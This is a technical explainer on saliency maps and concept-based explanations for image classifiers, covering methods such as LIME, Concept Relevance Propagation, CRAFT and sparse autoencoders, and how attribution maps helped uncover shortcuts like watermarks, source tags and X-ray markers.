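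*A* is the value of the saliency map at a pixel, *M* is 1 inside the segment and 0 outside it, and *Z* is the number of pixels in the segment. The formula gives the segment's mean, as in the 16-pixel example. Hinns and Martens then drop the sign, so a segment with values of 5 and −5 gets 0, while one with −3 everywhere gets 3. They average first because they want segments with consistent evidence to rank above segments with mixed evidence. Because they drop the sign, the table doesn't show whether a segment counted for or against the class.

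The segment names come from DINO-X, a segmenter that looks for whatever objects or parts a user lists. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT to propose twelve distinctive parts for each class, then removed any that were too abstract or too hard to detect. The names let them combine the same feature across photographs, wherever it appears in each one. Grouping saliency maps by where their bright areas fall would separate watermarks that appear in different corners.

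A segment's saliency can be averaged across photographs in two ways, which give different results when some photographs don't contain the segment. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 photographs, with a mean saliency of 10 in those 20, and eyes appear in all 100, with a mean saliency of 3. "Relative" aggregation averages over only the photographs that contain the segment, which gives 10 for the watermark and 3 for the eyes, so it is better for finding a rare shortcut. "Absolute" aggregation counts a missing segment as zero, which gives 2 and 3, and better describes the class as a whole.

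Hinns and Martens first applied the tables to a trained VGG-16, using 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. Their saliency method was Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers much as LRP does. For Chihuahuas, parts of the face ranked highest, with the eyes first. Five other saliency methods gave similar rankings, but they warn that this agreement can mislead. They rank an undetected segment last in their diagrams, so a part that DINO-X finds often will tend to rank high with any saliency method.

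Their second experiment used photographs of six actions. The training images show the actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water. The researchers trained one network on these images and another on a mixture that included photographs with other settings, and they also cropped and flipped the images for the second network. In the tables for climbing, diving and fishing, the person was more important for the second network than for the first, and segments such as rock, water and sea were generally less important. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables. The comparison suggests that the tables can reveal a difference between two classifiers, though it doesn't separate the effect of the new settings from that of the cropping and flipping.

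In the third experiment, Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark, then made tables from test images that all had one. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training images carried it. Accuracy on test images with and without watermarks remained similar until the share passed 25%, so the tables revealed the problem at a lower share than an accuracy test would have.

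As the share rose further, the average rank of the watermark improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, but the difference in accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. When the difference reached 50 points, the network classified every picture without a watermark as a horse. The rank was therefore a poor measure of how much the network depended on the watermark. Accuracy can also miss the watermark's influence, because a watermark can change the class scores without changing which class has the highest score.

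Finding the watermark also required someone to suspect it. Hinns and Martens replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the twelve prompts. They criticise Global Saliency, a method from 2019, because it measures only one segment chosen in advance. Using twelve segments widens the search and allows each value to be compared with others, but a shortcut that nobody has listed still has no row in the table, because DINO-X doesn't outline it. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, missed objects and segments of the wrong size make the tables less useful, and that choosing the prompts takes expertise.

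### Switching segments on and off

A segment's importance can also come from experiments on the classifier, without any pixel map. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many copies of a photograph and greys out a random selection of superpixels in each. The classifier gives a probability *f* for every copy. LIME then looks for a weighted sum *g* that predicts these probabilities from the list of visible superpixels, by minimising

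Σ π × (*f* − *g*)².

The sum runs over all the copies, and π is larger for copies that resemble the original photograph. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of superpixels (ten in the paper's image example) and then calculates their weights.

Suppose a photograph has two segments, a dog's head and some grass. The probability of "dog" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the head, 0.3 with only the grass and 0.2 with neither. Each of these probabilities equals a constant of 0.2, plus a weight of 0.6 if the head is visible and a weight of 0.1 if the grass is visible.

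A weighted sum fits less well when one segment can substitute for another. Suppose the probability is 0.9 if at least one of the dog's eyes is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering one eye at a time doesn't change the probability, so a method that only covered single segments would give both eyes an importance of zero. If all four copies count equally, the best weighted sum has a constant of 0.3 and a weight of 0.4 for each eye. The weights correctly show that the eyes matter, but the sum predicts a probability of 1.1 when both are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result.

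In an image example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the Inception network was shown a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. It gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The segments for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no choice of superpixels could explain why a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", because the evidence is the tint of the whole picture and not the presence of any one region.

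*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) replaced superpixels with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects and their parts without naming them. It also replaced LIME's weights with Shapley values, which average a segment's effect over every order in which the segments can be revealed, as the Shapley–Shubik method does for pixels. In the example with the eyes, each eye gets 0.4, half the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

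Twenty segments can be shown or hidden in more than a million combinations, so Sun and colleagues test a random sample of them. Even this took more than 24 hours per image on the original classifier. They therefore train a small network for each image to imitate the classifier's responses, reusing the classifier's last layer. This reduced the time to about four minutes, but the values now describe the small network, and their accuracy for the classifier depends on how closely the small network imitates it.

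Sun and colleagues revealed the segments of ImageNet photographs one by one, highest-ranked first, and averaged the class probability over the steps. Their method scored 83.4%, and LIME was next with 76.6%. LIME and the other main competitors used superpixels, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from SAM's segments rather than the new calculation. In a separate test, graduate students chose the most understandable of eight explanations for each of 200 photographs, and most of them preferred the new method for 137 of the photographs. An exact outline of a train can be easy to understand even if the classifier used only part of the train.

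### How much the choice of segments matters

LIME normally uses a superpixel algorithm called Quickshift. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) was an early study of whether other algorithms would change the explanations. Later work suggests that the choice of algorithm can matter more than the importance formula, which usually gets more attention.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) broke several perturbation methods into their steps and tested more than 300 combinations on three convolutional networks. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid or into about 49 superpixels made with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. An explanation scored higher if the classifier's output fell quickly when they covered the most important pixels first and slowly when they covered the least important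 first. With thousands of perturbed copies per photograph, four formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. The choice between a grid and superpixels significantly affected the score.

The formula did matter when there were only 50 random copies. LIME and SHAP then scored 6.8%, while two formulas that average the outputs scored 16.0%. This is probably because LIME and SHAP have to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 results, so almost any random fluctuation ends up in the weights.

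Pihlgren and Främling also found that maps scored better when the values blended gradually from one segment to the next. A pixel halfway between segments with values of 10 and 2 would get about 6. The sharp edges of a segment map may therefore be a poor guide to where the evidence stops. Part of the gain could also come from the test, because the program covers pixels with equal values in an arbitrary order.

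Superpixels work better on photographs than on scanned documents, where the meaning is in the lines of text and the layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and applied LIME to invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with grids and with boxes that a text-recognition program draws around printed text.

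| Segments | Agreement between runs | Fit of the weighted sum (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one segment for the rest of the page | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page. Insertion is the average probability as the important segments appear, so higher is better. Deletion is the average probability as they disappear, so lower is better.

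Text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, but the most repeatable explanations came from a grid of 16 rectangles drawn without regard to the text. Much of the gain in agreement therefore seems to come from having fewer segments, which leaves LIME with fewer weights to estimate. Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement fell as they made the grids finer. The other scores are also sensitive to the choice of segments. In the last row, adding one segment for the rest of the page to the same text boxes lowered insertion from 0.76 to 0.18.

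The choice of segments also affected whether LIME revealed a known shortcut. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal the type of document, and earlier researchers found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages and found that LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the segments were text boxes. When the segments were SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst would almost certainly have missed it.

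Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC merges the code with the surrounding background, which dilutes the code's importance. That would happen if importance were averaged over pixels, but the explanation is less convincing for LIME. Masking a superpixel that contains the whole code and some blank paper still removes the code, so the probability should still fall. The loss of importance is easier to explain if SLIC splits the code between several superpixels, or if there are so many segments that random variation hides the code's effect. The low R² for SLIC would fit either explanation.

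Shapley values also depend on the segments. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares heatmaps made with no segments, with a grid, with SLIC and with segments designed to follow meaningful parts, and the four kinds look clearly different. It judges them by localisation rather than faithfulness, and prefers the last kind because the importance falls on meaningful regions instead of the background.

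### What comes from the classifier

In methods that score ready-made segments or switch them on and off, every outline and name comes from the segmenter or the person who prompts it. The classifier affects only each segment's value, which also depends on which pixels the segmenter grouped together. If a segment map shows a whole dog in bright red, the evidence about the classifier is a single number, such as the mean saliency of the dog's pixels or the fall in probability when the dog is hidden. The head alone could produce that number, so the dog's outline is not evidence that the classifier recognised its shape.

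The GraphCut method combines the two sources differently. The gradient map affects the outline by supplying the colours, but the outline also includes pixels with no evidence from the classifier.

Comparisons can help separate the classifier's effect on a ranking from the effect of the segments. In the watermark experiment, the test images and prompts stayed the same while the networks changed, so the watermark's rise in the tables must have come from the networks. In the document study, the classifier stayed the same while the segments changed, so the identification code's fall from first place to about 39th is not evidence about the classifier. Someone with only one classifier can still repeat the explanation with another segmenter, and should be wary of any ranking that changes.

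## What did Olah et al. add by joining feature visualisation to saliency?

A segment labelled "dog's head" may matter to a classifier because of its fur, its ears or its colour. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined saliency with feature visualisation to try to find out which of these mattered.

Olah et al. had two complaints about saliency maps of pixels. First, a pixel is a poor unit of explanation. Its meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the picture still shows the same thing, and it is far removed from an idea like "Labrador retriever". Second, a map covers only one class at a time and doesn't let the viewer examine a point more closely.

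Grouping the pixels of a photograph into segments partly addresses the complaint about pixels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues instead applied attribution to the hidden layers, so one can ask whether a floppy ear detected at some position mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether a pixel's colour did.

### Slicing the cube of activations

Olah et al. use GoogLeNet in their examples because its units seemed unusually meaningful. A hidden layer's activations form a cube that can be sliced by position or by channel. A slice at one position shows what the layer detected there, and a slice of one channel is a map of where the layer detected that channel's feature.

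Raw activation values mean very little. Learning that unit 538 responded slightly doesn't help even an expert, as the announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes. The article therefore introduces the semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with a feature visualisation of its channel and sorts the pairs by activation strength. For a position on a Labrador's ear, the list might start with pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur.

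Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it. Some channels also respond to things with no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. But a dictionary depends on the quality of its pictures, and the experiments with people and with altered networks showed that these pictures can mislead.

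Feature visualisation can also produce one picture for all the activations at a position. Doing this at every position gives an activation grid, a mosaic that shows edges in an early layer and parts of objects in a later one. Stronger activations get larger tiles, so a strong response to grass would get a large tile even if it had no effect on the score for "Labrador retriever".

### From detection to influence

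The article estimates that effect by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is the gradient-times-input method, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

Suppose a layer has two channels, "floppy ear" and "fur". At one position their activations are 2 and 1, and the gradients of the "Labrador retriever" score with respect to them are 0.5 and −1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of +1 and −1, which sum to 0. A saliency map with one value per position would be blank there, as it would be if neither channel had responded.

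Adding up each channel over all positions avoids this cancellation but can cause another. Here is the same example with a second position, where the gradients are different:

| | Floppy ear | Fur | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0 |
| Second position | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Total for the channel | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two channels now seem equally helpful, even though fur counted against the class at the first position. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of total lose a lot of information.

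Their display of attribution by position addresses the complaint about single classes. For every position, they calculate the attribution to all 1,000 classes, then compress the 1,000 numbers into a few that fit on one map. Pointing at a position shows the classes it supports most. The display can also trace attribution from one hidden layer to another. Class activation mapping uses a hidden layer too, but adds up the channels before drawing the map, so the viewer can't tell which detectors were responsible.

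Attribution by channel shows the detectors that contributed most to a class, each with its feature visualisation and a heatmap of where it responded. For a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, a user can compare the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat". The attribution is an estimate from a gradient, with the same weaknesses as gradient times input for pixels, such as saturation. The announcement's claim that one can see the network detect a floppy ear and see this raise the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle" is therefore a little too strong. To find out whether the ear detector raised the probability, one would have to switch it off and run the network again.

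The maps by position also depend on two corrections. GoogLeNet's max-pooling made the gradients noisy, so Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues shared each gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations. If the inputs to a pooling step are 3 and 1, the true gradient gives everything to the 3, while the corrected version gives a quarter to the 1, even though a slight change to the 1 would not affect the output. They also cancelled the checkerboard patterns that pooling leaves in the gradient. Both corrections make the map easier to read, but they also produce part of its smoothness. The article says that the exact attribution method doesn't matter for its purposes, which is reasonable for a demonstration of displays, but the method would matter to someone who wanted to know why the network had chosen a class.

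### Groups of positions and channels

A layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations, too many for anyone to inspect. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few groups. They flattened the cube of activations into a table with one row for each position and one column for each channel, then approximated the table with a small number of patterns that contain no negative numbers.

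For example, the table for three positions and three channels might be:

| | Floppy ear | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly. One combines two parts floppy ear with one part fur, and has strength 2 at the left ear and 1 at the right ear. The other is only the snout channel, and has strength 3 at the nose. Each group therefore has a mixture of channels, which one can turn into a feature visualisation, and a map of where the mixture occurs. The groups won't reproduce a real layer exactly, and the explanation omits whatever they don't reproduce.

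Excluding negative numbers makes the groups a less efficient summary, but in the researchers' experience it also makes them more independent and meaningful. The groups are specific to one photograph, so a group found in one picture of a Labrador can't simply be looked up in another.

The user also has to choose what to factorise. Activation groups summarise what the layer detected, gradient groups summarise what would change the output, and attribution groups summarise what produced it. The article's main example uses activations, so a prominent group in it may have had little influence on the class.

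### Doubts about the displays

The article calls its displays speculative and discusses several reasons to distrust them. One is that a unit may mean different things in different photographs, as with the polysemantic unit that responds to both cats and cars.

Another concern is that attribution can depend on the path from a baseline to the input. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two pixel values, integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method divide the credit between the pixels differently. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought this was no problem between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from pixels. This is some reason to prefer late layers, but the article gives no measurements to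 support it.

They also warned that a display can lead people to false conclusions even if everything in it is accurate. The activation grid seems to carry this risk, since a viewer could easily assume that a large tile is an important one.

Olah et al.'s most interesting warning is that training a network to produce explanations people approve of might change the explanations without changing the reasons for its decisions. Such training is possible because nearly all the calculations behind the displays are differentiable, and the hope would be that the network learns to decide for the right reasons. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that feature visualisations can change while the reasons stay the same, by altering a network's pictures with almost no effect on its accuracy.

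The article shows that one can build such displays and that they look informative for a few photographs. It contains no user study or controlled experiment, and it leaves to later work the question of whether the displays lead anyone to a correct conclusion about a classifier.

### Tracing one channel to the pixels

Some of that work looked for the channels that matter in a single photograph. In the supplement to *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) selected a set of channels for each photograph. They then reconstructed one image from the original activations and another from the masked activations. Comparing the two shows which features the mask affected. The masks ranged from one channel, for an Italian greyhound, to 100, for a fireboat, so a list of the top few detectors may be enough for some photographs and far too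 short for others.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which produces a separate pixel map for each channel. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score down through the layers. Suppose a "fur" channel receives a relevance of 3 for "dog" and an "eye" channel receives 1. To map the fur, CRP sets the eye channel's relevance to zero and passes only the 3 down to the pixels. The values in the map add up to 3, so a user can see where the fur was and that it accounted for three quarters of the total.

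CRP shows what a channel detects by using real photographs instead of synthetic images. It selects the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class, which aren't always the ones that activated it most. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the difference with several channels that respond to buttons. In a photograph of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs of the channels' relevance were nearly reversed. A map of activations would have shown similar responses from all of these channels.

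The maps can also explain a bright region in more detail. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted the bird's head. CRP separated the evidence into channels for a red spot, black eyes, stripes and dots, and the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant. Achtibat and colleagues also added up each channel's relevance within superpixels to make a segment map that labels each region with its most relevant channel. The red-spot channel ranked second in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. The researchers acknowledge that the channel names are their own interpretations of the example photographs. The relevance values also still depend on how the network arranges its calculations.

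Their best evidence comes from a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. Several channels were relevant at the watermark, and the example photographs suggested that the network used them to detect writing. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that these had helped the classification but were not decisive. They then searched for other classes in which one of the channels was relevant, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it might have harmed legitimate classifications. An ordinary saliency map of the safe would have revealed the watermark, but not its connection to the other classes.

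In a user study, people who saw CRP explanations were also better than those who saw ordinary maps at judging whether a border around the image had affected a prediction.

### Concepts shared by a whole class

CRP initially treats each channel as one concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) returned to non-negative matrix factorisation but applied it to many photographs at once. It collects photographs that the classifier assigns to a class, cuts them into crops, and factorises the activations of all the crops together. A concept is then a mixture of channels that recurs across the class, and the crops in which it is strongest show what it might mean. If a concept seems muddled, CRAFT splits it into parts by taking the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer.

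CRAFT measures the importance of concepts by varying their strengths instead of using a gradient. Suppose the score is 3*u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are the strengths of two concepts and both are 1 in the photograph. The program repeatedly multiplies each strength by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the score varies. The effect of *u* is three times as large as that of *v*, and variance grows with the square of the effect, so *u* accounts for 90% of the variance and *v* for 10%. CRAFT's measure, the total Sobol index, also includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others.

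Finally, CRAFT works out how each concept's strength depends on the pixels, so any of the usual saliency methods can produce a map for it. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. This plausibly explains the mistake, but people name the concepts by looking at crops, and another viewer might have called the second one "thick white fabric".

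Fel and colleagues tested their ranking of concepts by importance on more than 100,000 images. Removing concepts in that order lowered the class score faster than removing them in an order based on gradients. They also asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Experts succeeded 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the concepts were fairly coherent. CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's decisions in two of three tasks, but in the third, people who used it did worse than people without explanations.

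In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) use a game to name the concepts. They cluster channels that respond in the same part of a photograph and show players only that part. Players guess the class, then say which features led them to that guess. This avoids relying on the researchers' descriptions, but players describe only the visible region and can't see what the channels respond to in other photographs. If the region contains a cat's nose, players will probably write "nose" even if the channels respond to fur.

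### Learned features in recent work

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses sparse autoencoders to find concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a larger one. It converts them into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a feature, will correspond to one concept, even where a single unit of the original network responds to several.

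In CRAFT, the classifier never uses the concepts to make its decision, so CRAFT has to estimate their importance afterwards. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building a sparse autoencoder into the classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, so everything that reaches the class score has passed through the concepts. The layers are B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. As a result, the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the class score, and those of the pixels add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one photograph, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

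Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call these explanations faithful, but contributions that sum exactly to the output don't show how it would change if a concept or pixel were missing. For example, a B-cos unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 might multiply its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between weights and input. For the input (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the pixels contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second pixel to zero reduces the weighted sum to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, more than the second pixel's contribution of 3.2, because the lower cosine also reduces the first pixel's contribution. The method also requires a classifier designed for it, so it can't explain one that already exists. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their classifier's accuracy on ImageNet remains competitive and that users found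 its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

It is less clear how often the features are meaningful. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) concludes that they are valid and interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three image networks and three datasets, 27 combinations in all, and tested whether a verbal description of a feature could predict its activations.

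Their procedure divides each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and has one model describe each square. A language model reads the descriptions for five photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposes what the squares have in common. It then uses this proposal to predict the activations in ten other photographs, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

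The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder reproduced the original activations well (*R*² between 0.89 and 0.99). Accurate reproduction is therefore poor evidence that the features are understandable. The score also did not correlate strongly with an existing measure of whether a feature responds to only one kind of thing, so a researcher's conclusions could depend on which measure they choose.

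The procedure may have caused some of the low scores. A description of a square leaves out much of what it looks like, and Chiaburu and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate this loss from a lack of meaning in the features. The scores do contain some information, since shuffling the descriptions in one test lowered the average to about zero. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that researchers still lack a good test on complex images where the correct concepts are known.

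Even an accurately described feature may have little effect on the classification. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an aircraft classifier, cites advice from Stevens and colleagues that researchers should also change a feature and observe how the output changes, rather than relying only on the images that activate the feature most.

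## Does a highlighted object show that the classifier relies on that object?

Researchers often treat a bright object in a saliency map as evidence of how a classifier reaches its decisions. *EpistoNet*, a paper on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, calls it "obvious" from a Grad-CAM map that its model focuses on lung opacities, the cloudy areas that are the main sign of infection. *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays* claims to "verify" from its maps that its model doesn't rely on inappropriate parts of the image. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

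1. The map highlights a region.
2. The region contains a certain object.
3. The classifier therefore uses that object.
4. It therefore recognises the object as a person would.

It is easier to see where a highlighted region is than what it contains, because many maps are coarse. Another method or baseline may also highlight a different region. For one COVID-19 classifier in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas such as the lower lungs. Gradient maps of the same classifier highlighted similar areas, but their finer detail also revealed monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the X-rays.

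The last two steps are claims about the classifier, and testing them usually means changing the picture and seeing how the output responds.

### Covering parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or only used the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class for each position. The resulting grid is a saliency map. It is better evidence than most saliency maps that the classifier uses what is highlighted, because a low value means that covering that place lowered the probability.

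Zeiler and Fergus covered different parts of three photographs with a square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The network still answered "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it answered "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible. In a photograph of a car, the probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. The third photograph contained several objects. The strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to faces, but the probability fell most when the square covered a dog. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects.

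The conclusion seems right for these photographs. A grey square could confuse a network by itself, because photographs rarely contain one, but the same square had little effect in most other places. The "tennis ball" answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "tennis ball" score may not have risen. Once the "Pomeranian" score falls far enough, softmax gives the highest probability to the class with the next-highest score.

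Three photographs cannot show how often a network uses the object rather than the background. The experiment also does not show what about the dog's face mattered.

### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Maps have been most convincing when they revealed that a classifier was using something it shouldn't. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately.

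Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation were bright over the horse and rider for the neural network, but some of those for the Fisher vector classifier were brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, because the researchers both removed and added it, and had a second classifier for comparison.

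They also used a program to group similar maps, a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. It found four strategies for recognising horses: the horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The appendix to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* explains that the hurdles appear because many of the horse pictures without a tag came from riding competitions.

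The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that a program had added to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through the maps themselves. *Ensuring medical AI safety* points out that grouping only works for shortcuts in a well-defined place. It would probably miss a tint over the whole photograph, for example.

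*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) repeated the horse experiment with a different kind of model, trained to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet photographs. In some of the model's maps, watermarks, bars and fences scored higher than the horses. According to the paper, these features helped during training, and nothing in the training indicated that they would be undesirable later.

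Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave a classifier a shortcut for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part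 of the change, though probably not most of it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more realistic case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained a COVID-19 classifier as other groups had, by combining X-rays from two sources. Before removing unsuitable images, they had 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital and 408 with it from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label. The classifier did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

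DeGrave and colleagues made maps with expected gradients. Many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. But some highlighted the lungs, and anyone who saw only those maps could have concluded that the classifier was using signs of disease, as *EpistoNet* concluded about its own model.

To test whether the classifier relied on the letters, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much for the positive X-ray, and only four raised them more for the negative one. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative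 X-ray to the top corners, closer to where they appear in the positive X-rays, the odds rose about 700-fold.

These tests show that the classifier used the letters and the position of the shoulders, but they don't show that it ignored the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained separate networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the letters, the borders and how cloudy the lungs were, and the classifier reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the classifier's performance came from signs of disease. This estimate is rough, because a fall in performance at new hospitals doesn't measure how much each cue contributed. It could also be too high, because some shortcuts, such as the position of the patient, also worked on the Spanish X-rays.

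In the horse and X-ray studies, researchers used the maps to decide what to test, but most of the proof came from editing the pictures. The maps were also easier to interpret because the suspicious region held something irrelevant. A source tag has no legitimate connection with horses, so relying on it is a mistake whether the classifier responds to its letters, its contrast or its position. A map that highlights the horse itself is much harder to interpret, because it then matters which features of the horse the classifier responds to.

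### Where, but not what

Suppose an object covers four pixels, with the values 1 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. A brightness classifier adds the four values. A diagonal classifier adds the top left and bottom right values and subtracts the other two. Both classifiers give the object a score of 2, which falls to 0 if we replace the object with black pixels. A segment map based on this test would give the object an importance of 2 for both classifiers. If we move both bright pixels to the top row, the brightness classifier still gives 2, but the diagonal classifier gives 0.

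Maps of real photographs have the same limit, and naming the segment doesn't remove it. A high value for "eyes" in a Segment Attribution Table could mean that their shape mattered, or only that they were dark. To find out, one would have to change the shape or the darkness alone and check whether the classifier's answer changes. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes such counterfactual tests, which alter one or a few factors and hold everything else constant.

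The husky experiment shows how easily people assume that a classifier relies on the object they see in a highlighted region. A student who saw bright superpixels at the bottom of the photograph would naturally say "snow". That is nearly right, but the classifier also predicted "wolf" for light backgrounds without snow. Someone who expected it to fail only in snow would not have expected it to mislabel a husky on pale sand.

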